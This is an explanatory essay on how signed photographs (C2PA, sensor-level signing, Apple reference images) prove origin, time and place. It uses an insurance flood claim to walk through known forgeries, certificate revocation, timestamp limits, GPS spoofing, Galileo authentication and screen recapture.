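Six months before Apple's announcement, researchers at ETH Zurich presented a sensor chip that also signs data at the moment of capture. Fernando Cardes and Felix Franke developed it for images, video and sound. PetaPixel reports that the signature can then be stored in a public register that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain. Anyone can check a recording by comparing the original data with the signature in the register. Franke argues that it then hardly matters whether the people and equipment that process and transmit the data are trustworthy.

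The insurer would not need to trust a service like Apple's cloud, but she would need the original data. For a photograph, that means the raw readings, which someone must still process into a picture of Mill Street. If the householder does this, the insurer has to repeat the processing herself or trust the householder's version. Apple's second stage is meant to solve this problem. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could certify a crop, might solve it without a trusted company if someone could make them work for every step of the image processing.

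The public register could also reduce privacy. If each chip signs with a single key, anyone could group the entries from one camera. Apple avoids this by replacing the sensor's signature with its own.

Cardes says that faking data from the chip would require a physical attack on it, which would take so much effort that mass-producing fakes for social media would be practically impossible. That is plausible for false data, but PetaPixel's word "foolproof" is too strong, because the chip would also sign a photo of a picture on a monitor. Manufacturing is the greater obstacle. Camera makers could add C2PA through software and firmware updates, but signing in the sensor requires a new sensor, and Cardes and his colleagues are still looking for ways to reduce the cost. Apple could order custom sensors for a phone it designs, but a camera company that buys standard sensors has less control over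 what they contain.

### What "semantic authenticity" covers

Apple's paper describes its first requirement, "semantic authenticity", in three ways that are easy to confuse. The formal requirement is that a reference image must "faithfully show what the sensor captured", which is close to claim 3 on the list of seven claims. The explanation that follows is about whether the picture corresponds to "the scene that was actually photographed", which is close to claim 4. The introduction describes the problem in terms of photographs whose role is to "prove that something actually happened", which is close to claim 7.

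The system supports the first of the three. Apple's signature covers claim 1, that the file is unchanged, and the certified sensor key and its link to the Secure Enclave cover claim 2. Signing inside the chip gives much better evidence than a Pixel 10 can for claim 3, that the pixels came from the sensor, because the insurer no longer has to assume that the phone's connections and operating system were sound. The public development step also shows that the finished picture follows from those pixels, which is only implicit in the list. "Faithfully" still allows for the colour estimates made in demosaicing, which could matter if the insurer wanted to use the exact shade of brown to judge whether the water came from the river or a sewer.

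Apple does not promise that either stage checks what was in front of the lens. macprime notes in its summary that a reference image establishes where the picture came from, not whether the subject was genuine. "Semantic" normally refers to meaning, and to an insurer the Mill Street photo means that a river flooded a house she covers. A reference image could show her the water on the doors exactly as the sensor recorded it, but she would still have to find out which street it was and where the water came from.

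## How false images have received valid signatures

Around 2010, a security company copied signing keys out of Canon and Nikon cameras and used them to sign fakes on a computer. In two recent cases, on a Nikon camera in 2025 and Google's Pixel phones in 2026, the key stayed inside the device, which signed a picture its sensor had never recorded. Claim 2 failed in the older cases, because a signature no longer showed that a camera had made it. In the recent cases, claim 2 held but claim 3 failed. An insurer would find these fakes harder to spot, because the certificate belongs to a genuine device.

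### Keys copied from Canon and Nikon cameras

Canon's mid-range and high-end cameras used to attach a code to each photograph so that people could check whether anyone had retouched the picture or changed its time or GPS coordinates. The Associated Press used the system, according to Computerworld.

ElcomSoft, a Russian security company, announced in its press release *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) that it had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera and could put a valid signature on any digital image. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) reported that ElcomSoft analyst Dmitry Sklyarov and his colleagues had demonstrated this with correctly signed pictures of astronauts planting the Soviet flag on the Moon and of the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle. Canon's own checking kit accepted images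 signed this way, and SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected every Canon camera made until then that had the signing feature.

Canon relied on an HMAC, a hash that a device computes from the file and a secret code. The same code both creates and checks the hash, so this method has no public key that a maker can safely hand out. The code was 256 bits long in the newer version of Canon's system, far too long to guess, but Sklyarov found it in readable form in the camera's working memory. Every camera of a given model used the same code, so reading one camera's memory was enough to forge photographs from all of them.

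In April 2011, Katalov reported in *Nikon Image Authentication System* that ElcomSoft had extracted the key from a Nikon camera and could make forged pictures pass Nikon's checking software. Both makers had assumed that a camera's owner couldn't get at its key. That is risky when the owner is the person whose honesty is in question, such as a householder making an insurance claim.

Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, recalled that a paper he co-authored fifteen years earlier had proposed using a hash chain to limit the damage from a stolen key. In a typical scheme of this kind, the camera replaces its secret with a hash of that secret after every photo and erases the old one. Because nobody can reverse the hash, a thief who extracts the current secret can forge later photographs but not earlier ones.

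ElcomSoft believed that Canon could not repair its design, and about six months after the first announcement it complained that Canon had done nothing about the problem. Makers have since moved keys into secure hardware, which defends well against this kind of attack, but neither of the recent forgers copied a key.

### The Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure feature

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025, as part of a new Nikon Authenticity Service that was still in beta. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had made the Z6 III sign a picture taken by another camera.

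The weakness was in multiple exposure, a feature that blends several shots into one picture. The Z6 III lets the photographer use a raw file already on the memory card as one of the shots, and the firmware didn't check whether that file had come from the camera's own sensor. Horshack supplied a file from a second Z6 III that had no signing enabled, and the image in it read "Hacked by Horshack!" The first camera processed and signed the picture, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted the result.

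Nikon had assumed that all the pixels in a finished picture came from the sensor in the same camera body, which was true except with one menu option. The private key was as safe as before. Horshack stressed that he had not broken the cryptography and called the feature a "soft target".

The picture in that first demonstration was a photograph of a graphic on a screen, so a sensor had at least recorded something. A few weeks later Horshack got a signature without using the lens. He converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed it. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* carries his account. The signed picture has an odd tint because he had not yet written a proper colour conversion, which he expected to be easy. Someone willing to do the same work could have obtained a valid signature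 on a generated picture of Mill Street under water.

PetaPixel suggested that the multiple-exposure mode should refuse files from cameras without a signing feature. Horshack proposed the simpler remedy of not signing multiple exposures at all. heise online's *Photo news* called more broadly for the companies behind Content Credentials to test one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays a camera's launch. Such testing makes sense because the flaw came from two features that each worked as intended, and a review of how the camera stores its key would not have found it. The column also judged the actual damage small, since few people use these signatures yet.

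Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, but this only stopped photographers from installing new certificates. A camera that already had one went on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. A fraudster could keep signing by staying offline. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reports that Nikon announced by email later that month that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. According to heise online, Nikon also switched off its online checks of C2PA signatures for all its cameras.

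Other checking sites kept accepting the forgeries because they didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned on that check in one tool, his images failed. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to make the check automatic. He also told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. Not every tool had made that change by the following spring, when Golaszewski's team got opposite results from two certified checkers.

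Nikon promised to announce the service's return once it had solved the problem. Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still off. The camera's next firmware update came out on 14 October 2026. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lenses, menu names and an overexposure fault, but not signing.

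### Forgeries signed by Pixel phones

Google's Pixel Camera app has no comparable menu option, and it keeps its keys in a separate security chip. But *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows an AI-generated image that verifies as an unedited photograph straight from that app. Buchanan, a security researcher, also posted a video he had not filmed to YouTube, which labelled it "captured with a camera". He chose Google's app for its Level 2 assurance because he wanted to attack the strongest target.

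He did this by taking control of Android, the phone's operating system. The signing key stayed in the security chip, but whoever controls the operating system can send the chip requests that appear to come from the camera app, and the chip will sign whatever data they contain.

Google designed key attestation to keep such phones from getting certificates. Owners usually take control of an Android phone by unlocking its start-up software and installing a modified system. Unlocking wipes the phone, and the attestation then shows that the start-up software is unlocked, so Google refuses to issue a certificate. Buchanan's phones had started up normally, with Google's own software and the start-up lock in place. He then took control through a flaw in the running system, and doing so changed nothing that the attestation records. Every item in the attestation was therefore true, and Google's servers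 issued a certificate to a phone that an attacker controlled.

The system depends on Google closing such flaws quickly. Google can then require phones to have the latest update before they get a certificate, and an updated phone should no longer be open to the old attack. Buchanan gives three reasons why this doesn't work well enough:

- When he published, software that exploits such a flaw with a single click was freely available and worked on fully updated Pixels. He thinks such exploits now appear faster than Google can ship fixes, partly because of language models.
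- Governments and phone-forensics companies collect flaws that they keep secret, and he regards these as exactly the organisations one would not want forging photographs.
- Cheap physical attacks on a phone's hardware work whatever updates it has. He used one for his first forgeries and switched to software because it was easier.

An update to one cheap Samsung phone blocked his first hardware method, but he believes makers can stop hardware attacks only in theory. He concludes that C2PA signing on Android is broken and nobody can realistically fix it.

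This is a fair verdict on whether a signature can prove claim 3 on an Android phone, but the difficulty and cost of the attack also matter to an insurer. While a one-click exploit is in circulation, a claimant with no technical skill could sign a generated image of a flood for the price of a used phone. After Google fixes the flaw, the same forgery again requires a secret exploit or some work on the hardware, which is perhaps worth the trouble only for a large claim, such as one over a factory. Forgeries made before the fix keep their valid signatures, and nothing in the file distinguishes them from genuine photographs taken in the same weeks.

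Buchanan writes that he reported the problems to the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. The only response from Google he records is that the "captured with a camera" label disappeared from his video, apparently removed by hand. His forgeries also show that Google's condition for trusting a Pixel's signature, an up-to-date app and operating system, is too weak, since a Pixel with the latest patches could sign a fake.

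### False data on the sensor's connection

An attacker can also feed false readings into the connection between the sensor and the processor, without altering the operating system. Horshack did part of the work this requires when he made his pug, because he had to convert a finished picture back into the mosaic of single-colour readings that a sensor produces. He could then load the result into the Z6 III as a file, but on a phone without such a feature, the attacker would have to build a circuit that delivers the readings at the speed and in the format the processor expects. One still picture would not be enough, because the phone continuously adjusts its exposure and focus and merges several frames. The false frames would have to respond to these adjustments much as a real scene does.

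For a single flood claim, this is far more work than running a one-click exploit. Its one advantage for a patient fraudster is that software updates can't remove the circuit.

Signing in the sensor, as the iPhone 18 Pro does, blocks both this attack and Buchanan's, because the false pixels would lack the sensor's signature. A foreign raw file like Horshack's would fail for the same reason. Apple could still make a mistake like Nikon's in the software that develops the photo on its servers, for example by adding a feature that blends in unsigned pictures. Apple lets outsiders examine that software, whereas Nikon's flaw was discovered only because a customer experimented with his camera.

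A sensor that signs photographs holds a key that can be stolen, but giving each sensor its own key limits the damage. Anyone who managed to extract one of these keys could forge photographs from only one iPhone, whereas the code in one Canon camera made it possible to forge photographs from any camera of that model.

Buchanan wrote about Apple's design when it was still a rumour, three weeks before Apple published it. He guessed that Apple's control of both hardware and software would give it a significant advantage, and that the easiest remaining attacks might then be optical ones, such as photographing a screen.

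### Revoking certificates, sensors and single photos

After discovering forgeries, a maker can fix the flaw for future photographs, but the fix doesn't invalidate existing signatures. To invalidate those, the maker or its certificate authority revokes a certificate, declaring that people should no longer trust it or any signature that depends on it. Revocation doesn't fix the device, so Nikon also had to stop issuing certificates. If it had issued new ones without correcting the firmware, Horshack could have signed another false image.

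Revocation also affects genuine photographs. Nikon told customers by email that credentials on images from the affected period "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Most of those images were presumably ordinary photographs by people trying a new feature. Suppose Nikon's service had been running in March and the householder had photographed the flood with a Z6 III. Her photo would still be genuine after the revocation, but the insurer would have to treat it like a photo from a camera that doesn't sign images, because a checking tool would give the same result for a forged photo with a revoked credential.

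If a thief copied a key on a known date, the maker could date the revocation from then, and photos with reliable earlier timestamps would still count. The Z6 III, however, had the flaw from the first day of the service, so no earlier date was safe. C2PA also lets signing software obtain a certificate's revocation status when it signs. This helps show that the certificate had not been revoked at that moment, but Horshack's first forgery would have passed too, because Nikon didn't yet know that anything was wrong.

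Revoking a certificate changes nothing in the photo, which still has the right hash and a mathematically correct signature, so a checking tool has to consult the issuer's current information to find out about it. An insurer who checks the flood photo in March and pays in June should check it again before she pays, with a tool that looks for revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA's decision to make the revocation check optional defeats every security goal they examined, including basic tamper detection, because anyone with a compromised key can sign anything.

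C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. When a tool asks an issuer about a certificate, the issuer learns that somebody is looking at a file signed with it. The query reveals more on a Pixel, where each certificate covers only one photo. If the tool downloaded a list of revoked certificates instead, it could look up the certificate there and the issuer would learn nothing. This is a good argument for allowing such lists, which C2PA forbids, though they could become very long if an issuer of single-use certificates had to revoke a large batch.

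The number of genuine photos a revocation affects depends on how many share the certificate or the flaw. Google can revoke the certificate of a known forgery without affecting any other photo, but it can't find the other forgeries from the same phone. If it had recorded each phone's patch date with its certificates, it could revoke every certificate it issued while a particular flaw was unpatched. That would also invalidate the householder's photo if she had taken it during those weeks on a Pixel that had not been tampered with.

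Revoking the certificate behind Apple's signature would invalidate every reference image. Apple keeps a private record of sensors and photos, so it can instead withdraw individual images or every image from one sensor. Apple says it can do this without exposing the photographer's identity. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27*, based on a pre-launch test version of the software, reported that Apple would receive sensor data, a hash and a verdict on each photo but never the raw photo. A hash is enough to identify an image for withdrawal without showing what is in it.

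If someone extracted the key from one sensor, Apple could revoke that sensor's images without affecting those from other iPhones. Some honest photographs could still be revoked too. If the householder had bought her iPhone second-hand from the attacker, her picture of the flood would be revoked along with his forgeries. Revoking by sensor would also help much less against a flaw like Nikon's, which every camera of the model shared. Apple would then have to work out which images were made using the flaw, and its neural network could help only if the false data looked unusual. Otherwise Apple would face the same choice as Nikon, between leaving some forgeries valid and revoking every photo that the flaw could have affected.

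## What timestamps and geotags establish

Even if nobody has attacked the householder's phone and its sensor really recorded the brown water in the picture, the insurer still needs a date and an address (claims 5 and 6) before she pays. The phone writes a time and a position into the file, but it gets them from a clock and a radio receiver, and either reading can be wrong before the phone signs anything.

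### "No later than"

A phone's ordinary clock is the weakest source of time because its owner can change it. A householder could, for example, set it forward so that a flood on 1 March appears to have happened on 3 March, after her insurance policy began. A timestamp service uses its own clock instead. The phone sends the service a hash of the photo, not the photo itself. The service adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result, called a timestamp token. Most services follow RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The insurer then has to trust whoever runs the service, so C2PA (2025) keeps a trust list for timestamp services alongside its list for signers.

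*RFC 9921*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in February 2026, describes an RFC 3161 token as proof that a hash existed before a given time. Nobody can compute the hash of a file that doesn't exist yet, so if a token from 14:12 on 3 March contains the hash of the flood photo, the photo existed by then. But a photo from 2019 would get an equally valid token, and so would a photo from 1 March if the householder waited two days before requesting one. The token therefore wouldn't help an insurer who suspects that the photo is older than it seems.

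An upper limit on when a photo was taken helps when somebody might pass off a new photo as an old one. If the householder claims for an expensive kitchen and sends a photo of it with a token from 2 March, she can't have taken the photo in a friend's house after the flood. C2PA has a kind of manifest for such cases, which gives a file "proof of existence" at a trusted time. The insurer could add one on the day the flood photo arrives, to show that the insurer's staff didn't alter it after that day. An upper limit is also enough for the main use of timestamps in C2PA, which is to show that a device signed a photo before the device's certificate expired.

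### "No earlier than"

A lower limit requires the opposite order. The camera obtains a token, takes the photo, then signs the pixels and the token together. Nobody can predict a service's signature on a future time, so a signature that covers a token from 14:02 must have been made after 14:02. A photo of a hostage with that day's newspaper works in a similar way. The token doesn't contain a hash of the photo, which doesn't exist yet. A fraudster can use an old token, which only makes the limit less useful to him, but he can't get a token for a future time.

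The order in which the content, timestamp token and signature are created matters more than whether the signature covers the token. The IETF standard allows two arrangements. The service can timestamp a finished signature, or it can timestamp the content, and the device then signs the content and token together. In the second arrangement, the signature must be later than the token, but the content is still older because the token contains its hash. Neither arrangement limits how old the photo can be.

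Even a fresh token inside the signed data shows only when the device signed. That is also the time of capture if the device signs its sensor's readings at once and will sign nothing else. Nikon's Z6 III did not meet the second condition, because its multiple-exposure mode accepted a raw file from the memory card. If that camera had included a token from 3 March, the signature would have dated from 3 March or later, but the picture could still have been a year old. So the lower limit on the capture time is only as reliable as the evidence for claim 3, that the pixels came from the sensor.

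### Making timestamps without a connection

Timestamp services need an internet connection, which may well fail during a flood. Truepic's Lens, a toolkit that app makers can build into their own cameras, can sign photos online or offline, according to *Lens Documentation*. When the phone is online, Lens signs with a certificate valid for at most 24 hours and always adds a trusted timestamp. When the phone is offline, Lens uses a certificate valid for up to six months and adds no trusted timestamp.

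The short-lived certificate also gives a rough earliest time for the signature. The app signs with a certificate it already holds, so an unmodified copy of the app must have signed an online photo within the 24 hours before the certificate's expiry. For an offline photo, the certificate's start date may be months before the flood, and only the phone's own clock gives a more precise time.

The Pixel 10 has its own timestamp service. Lynch and Hanna explain that the phone keeps a second clock in a protected part of its processor, separate from the Android clock that the owner can change. The phone sets this clock from a trusted source whenever it is online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so a few days offline shouldn't matter much to an insurer. The phone can then sign a timestamp as soon as the householder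 presses the shutter. C2PA's certificate policy allows timestamp services on both servers and devices, according to a passage quoted by CAWG, a group that works on identity and authorship records for media files.

The householder's trick with the date would not change the protected clock. Her photo would show 3 March in its ordinary metadata and 1 March in the signed token, and an insurer who compared the two would see the conflict. If the phone's battery died during the flood, however, the clock would stop, and after a restart the phone would presumably have to go online before it could make a trustworthy timestamp again.

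Checking tools may not accept the timestamp token. In slides for a conference on photo metadata, Bray (2025), a software developer, noted that the Pixel 10's timestamp appeared as "untrusted", probably because his tool's list of timestamp services didn't include the phone's own. An insurer who saw the same label might suspect an honest householder of dishonesty, although the label doesn't indicate a problem with the photo.

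Like a token from a server, the Pixel's timestamp token proves on its own only that the picture existed no later than the stated time. That time is close to the moment of capture because Google's camera app requests the token then. Someone who had taken over Android, as Buchanan did, could give the phone an old picture to sign on 3 March and receive a correct timestamp for the new signature.

### Apple's two limits

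Apple uses two timestamp tokens to set the earliest and latest times a photo could have been taken. An iPhone 18 Pro requests a token from Apple's timestamp service every 15 minutes on average worldwide, depending on the network, and keeps the latest one. When someone takes a photo in reference mode, the sensor signs the stored token together with the pixels, which sets the earliest time. The phone then requests another token to set the latest time.

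Apple's paper describes the phone embedding both tokens and signing them with the sensor data. Gregory gives a more precise order, in which the sensor signs the early token and the phone adds the late one shortly afterwards. Only this order can work, because a phone could attach the late token to any photo unless the token contained a hash of data that the sensor had already signed.

The householder can't have owned an iPhone 18 Pro on any 3 March before 2027, so take that year, and let her press the shutter at 14:11. The width of the window then depends on her connection:

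| Situation | Earliest possible time | Latest possible time | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 14:02 on 3 March 2027 | 14:12 on 3 March 2027 | 10 minutes |
| Offline from 09:00 to 20:45 | 09:00 on 3 March 2027 | 20:45 on 3 March 2027 | 11 hours 45 minutes |
| Online, but nobody can check the early token | 31 March 2026 | 14:12 on 3 March 2027 | About 11 months |

In the online case, the early token was nine minutes old. If the phone received a new one exactly every 15 minutes, photos would be taken an average of seven and a half minutes after their early token. Offline, the phone can't renew the early token or fetch the late one, so the window grows at both ends. In the last row, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest possible date because the feature did not exist before then. That date would rule out a photo having been taken during a flood in 2019, but not during one in the autumn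 of 2026.

A dishonest owner can widen the window but can't make it exclude the true time. If the householder photographed the water on 1 March and kept the phone offline until 3 March, the window would run from 1 March to 3 March, and her policy began between those dates. The insurer should therefore check whether the earliest possible time falls after the start of the policy. Here it doesn't, so the photo doesn't show that the flood was insured. It doesn't show fraud either, since a neighbour whose phone mast lost power on 1 March would get the same window for an honest photo taken on 3 March.

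A twelve-hour window is narrow enough to show that she took the photo on 3 March, which is all that an insurer usually needs. It would be too wide to settle a dispute over whether the water arrived before or after the council opened a sluice gate at noon. Apple runs the service that issues both tokens, so both limits also depend on Apple's clock and honesty. Sending the finished image to an independent timestamp service would give independent evidence for the upper limit but not the lower one.

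### A new photograph of an old scene

All these designs establish when a photo was taken. If Mill Street also flooded in 2019 and the householder photographs a print of a picture from that year, her phone will correctly timestamp the new photo. The time of capture may be narrowed to a ten-minute window, but the flood shown happened eight years earlier.

Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Scoop* of somebody who photographs a large television showing an important event. The photographer forges nothing and doesn't mean to deceive anyone, yet viewers may think the photo dates from the event. If the footage is live, they have the right date, but the television could also be showing a repeat. A timestamp therefore dates the event only if something else shows that the camera was pointed at the event itself.

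### How a phone works out its position

Each satellite in a positioning system, such as America's GPS or the EU's Galileo, broadcasts the time and its own orbit. A phone notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With a perfect clock, the distances to three satellites would be enough to fix a position. But the signal travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, and a phone's clock is never that accurate. The phone therefore uses at least four satellites. For each one it has the same equation:

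measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × error of the phone's clock)

The true distance to each satellite depends on the phone's three coordinates, so four satellites give four equations for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and the phone's clock error. The camera app copies the latitude and longitude into the photo's metadata as a geotag.

Under an open sky, a phone's position is typically accurate to within about five metres. Between rows of houses, satellite signals bounce off the walls and arrive late, so the calculated distances to the satellites are too long. The resulting error can be tens of metres, which could put the householder's photo in the street behind hers.

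Indoors, satellite signals may be too weak to use. The phone then estimates its position from Wi-Fi networks and phone masts with known locations, or falls back on an earlier reading. A photo of a flooded kitchen might therefore carry the position of the car park where the phone last had a good satellite signal. The flood may also have disabled the routers and masts on which the estimate depends. A wrong geotag on an indoor photo is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. The many decimal places in a geotag also make it look like stronger evidence of location than it is, even when it is correct.

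A signature on the coordinates proves only that the receiver reported them. Golaszewski's team found that the Pixel 10 Pro leaves them out of the hash. A participant in the forum thread *Missing warnings about the C2PA* claims that the Pixel leaves out all of the photo's ordinary metadata (EXIF), though others in the thread dispute this. If the participant is right, anyone could also edit the capture time that most photo programs display without invalidating the signature, and an insurer checking the photo would have to read the time from the signed token.

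The signed part of the file is harder to alter. A tester for Android Authority tried some basic ways of faking the C2PA record of a Pixel 10 photo, and all of them failed. According to the same article, people can fake the phone model in ordinary EXIF.

### Supplying a false position

The cheapest way to fake a geotag is to turn on an Android developer setting that lets an app supply a made-up position. The setting is meant for testing maps without travelling, and it requires no radio equipment. Turning it on doesn't alter the phone's start-up software, so key attestation wouldn't reveal it. Android marks such positions as simulated, and a camera app that signs coordinates has to check for the mark and reject any position that carries it. An attacker who has taken control of Android can remove the mark or change the coordinates before they reach the app.

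A fraudster can also falsify a geotag without tampering with the phone, by spoofing its satellite receiver. GPS World's *Galileo OSNMA authentication service now operational* defines spoofing as transmitting counterfeit satellite signals that lead a receiver to a false position. Satellite signals are so faint at ground level that a weak transmitter nearby can drown them out.

In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin steered a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent, using a purpose-built spoofer about the size of a briefcase. Five years later, researchers at Virginia Tech and their collaborators took over satellite navigation in a car with a portable spoofer that cost about $223 and was made from general-purpose parts, including a programmable radio, a small computer, a battery and an antenna. Transmitting fake navigation signals without permission is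 illegal in most countries, but someone who does it at low power inside a garage is unlikely to attract attention.

At that price, a householder who wanted to inflate a flood claim could afford radio spoofing, but would have little reason to use it while a software setting can fake the phone's position for free. Radio spoofing becomes worthwhile if the phone is secure enough to block false positions from software. Even Apple's sensor signing, if extended to geotags, would not protect against it, because the false position would enter through the antenna.

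A fraudster could also fake a location by recording genuine satellite signals in Mill Street on 3 March and playing them to the phone elsewhere two days later. The phone would compute a position in Mill Street and a satellite time of 3 March. A timestamp token would date the photo to 5 March, so an insurer who compared the two times would notice the conflict.

A live relay avoids that conflict. The fraudster puts an antenna in Mill Street and immediately relays its signals to a phone in a town 20 kilometres away. The phone computes the antenna's position. The extra distance delays every signal by the same 67 millionths of a second, and the positioning equations treat any delay common to all satellites as an error in the phone's clock.

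### Galileo's signed navigation data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) now lets receivers recognise counterfeit navigation data. Each satellite adds a short code to its data, computed with a key that is still secret. About 30 seconds later the system broadcasts the key, and the receiver uses it to recompute the code and check that the two match. By then the receiver no longer accepts new codes made with that key, so a forger can't use it to fake the data.

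The keys come from a hash chain, which Galileo broadcasts in reverse order. Each new key hashes to the one before it, so a receiver can confirm that a key is genuine, but nobody can work out the next key from it. The receiver also needs the approximate time from another source, because if someone had set its clock back, it might accept codes made with a key that was already public.

Galileo began broadcasting these authentication codes for public testing in November 2021, and the initial service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to *From Testing to Operations* by EUSPA, the EU agency that runs Galileo's services. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* describes Galileo as the first satellite navigation system to include authentication in its free open service worldwide. EU rules already require smart tachographs, which record how long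 lorry drivers have been at the wheel, to use the service. Tachographs and cameras face a similar problem, because a haulier may want to falsify a driving record just as a dishonest claimant wants to falsify a geotag.

Many receivers need only new software to check the codes, according to the European Space Agency. Standard photo metadata has no field that records whether a phone made the check, so the insurer couldn't tell from the geotag.

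Someone can still mislead a phone in several ways even when the satellite data is authenticated. IALA, an international body for marine navigation aids, points out that OSNMA makes spoofing easier to detect but does not prevent it, and does not protect against jamming, which means blocking the signals with noise. A jammed phone may fall back on Wi-Fi, and a fraudster can copy a Wi-Fi network's identifiers more easily than a satellite's.

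OSNMA also authenticates the satellite's time and orbit data, but not the signals' arrival times, which the phone uses to calculate its position. The live relay from Mill Street passes because it delivers genuine data and codes within a fraction of a second. The two-day-old recording fails, provided the phone has roughly the right date.

Phones usually combine several satellite systems, and a spoofer could counterfeit GPS while Galileo's data remained authentic. A receiver that compared the two would detect the disagreement. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces plans to extend authentication to more of Galileo's data and to GPS navigation data.

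A newer service also protects the timing. On the E6 frequency, Galileo encrypts the rapid code sequence that receivers use to measure distance, so a spoofer can't generate it in advance. Receivers store encrypted pieces of the sequence beforehand and decrypt them with keys from OSNMA, so users don't have to keep any secret of their own. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that testing on some of the satellites began on 3 December 2025, with encryption across the whole constellation due by the end of 2026. The service will be of little use to the insurer for now, because phones generally don't receive E6. A live relay would also pass on the encrypted signal intact, and the phone could detect the relay only if its clock were accurate enough to notice a delay of some millionths of a second.

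### Comparing the picture with the world

The contents of the picture provide evidence that doesn't depend on the phone's clock or location receiver. The insurer can check the place by comparing the house fronts with street-level imagery or by visiting. A flood allows another check, because still water lies level. If a survey shows that the doorstep of number 20 is 40 centimetres lower than that of number 2, the water should be about 40 centimetres deeper at number 20. A faked picture, or one of a similar terrace in the next town, probably wouldn't show this difference. Moving water can slope a little, so a discrepancy of a few centimetres isn't evidence against the picture.

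Shadows depend on place, date and time together. At midday the height of the sun above the horizon is 90° minus the latitude plus the sun's declination, which changes through the year. If Mill Street is at 52° north, the midday sun is at 30.3° on 1 March and 31.1° on 3 March, so a two-metre signpost on level ground casts shadows of 3.42 metres and 3.32 metres. Nobody could tell those apart in a photo of a flooded street, so shadows can't reveal that a householder has shifted the date by two days. They could reveal that a photo was taken in midsummer, when the same shadow measures 1.09 metres, but not that it was taken around 11 October, when the sun follows almost the same path as on 3 March.

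Shadows are more useful for the time of day. Around midday at that latitude, a shadow's direction changes by about 17° an hour, so an examiner who can measure it to within 5° knows the time to within roughly 20 minutes. Shadows can therefore narrow the window of nearly twelve hours that Apple's offline tokens leave open, though only the tokens rule out October and establish the day. This method needs sunshine, which is often missing when a river floods.

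Weather records show whether it rained, but they can't separate one town from the next if the same rain fell on both. A nearby river gauge is much better evidence. If it shows that the water peaked at 11:00 and had dropped a metre by 14:00, a photo timestamped 14:11 with water halfway up the doors needs an explanation.

A forger can look up gauge readings, compute the shadows and draw the right house numbers, so agreement with public records doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. Disagreement is stronger evidence, if the insurer has considered ordinary causes such as a blocked drain that held the water back. Agreement is most convincing when it involves something the householder could neither control nor look up when she sent the photo, such as a floating wheelie bin that also appears in a neighbour's unpublished picture from the same afternoon.

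### Location data and the photographer's safety

Apple leaves location out of Reference Image partly for privacy, and a geotag can seriously endanger some of the people Gregory's organisation works with. His group began building its capture tools in response to claims that real footage from places such as Syria was false. If someone films soldiers from a bedroom window, the soldiers can use the video's geotag to find the house. The householder faces a smaller risk, but burglars can use the coordinates on a public photo of her flooded home to find it while it is empty.

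Apple's *Capture & Privacy* (2025) explains that users of its app for taking spatial photos and videos can turn location off for the app or remove it when they share a file. Removing location from a signed photo is harder, because deleting a geotag that the signature directly covers breaks the signature. Anyone can change a geotag outside the signature, such as the one on the Pixel 10 Pro.

A camera can put the location in its own C2PA assertion, which an editing program can later redact while leaving the assertion's hash in the signed list. Nobody can then substitute a different location, because the hash wouldn't match.

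The hash alone could still reveal the location. A town ten kilometres across contains only about 100 million positions one metre apart, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. The camera therefore has to add a long random number to the coordinates before hashing them. The householder could then publish the photo without its location and send the insurer the full version, and the same signature would be valid for both.

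## Photographs of screens and prints

Recapture can get a signature on a false picture without a software fault, whereas Horshack needed one in Nikon's firmware and Buchanan needed one in Android. A fraudster could generate a picture of Mill Street under water, show it on a large television and photograph the television with a Pixel 10. Claims 1 to 3 would hold, and only claim 4 would fail, because the sensor faced a picture of the street rather than the street itself. An iPhone 18 Pro would also sign a photograph of the television, and Apple's score for the raw data may not reveal the recapture.

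The trick of showing a camera a print or screen is older than signed photographs. Liu and colleagues recall that people used printed photos to fool early face-recognition systems, then moved to screens once displays matched prints in quality and could also play video. A forger who wanted to deceive the public didn't need to rephotograph a fake, because he could publish the file directly. Signed capture gives him a reason to photograph the fake first, and the more an insurer trusts the signature, the more he gains by doing so.

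### Kinds of recapture

The display can be a screen, a projection or a print. In a full recapture, the display fills the frame. Liu and colleagues made one by digitally removing a wallet from a photo, showing the edited version on a television and photographing the screen. In a partial recapture, real objects share the frame with the display, as when a person stands in front of a television that shows a famous place. A fraudster could do something similar by printing a brown tide mark and pasting it onto his kitchen wall.

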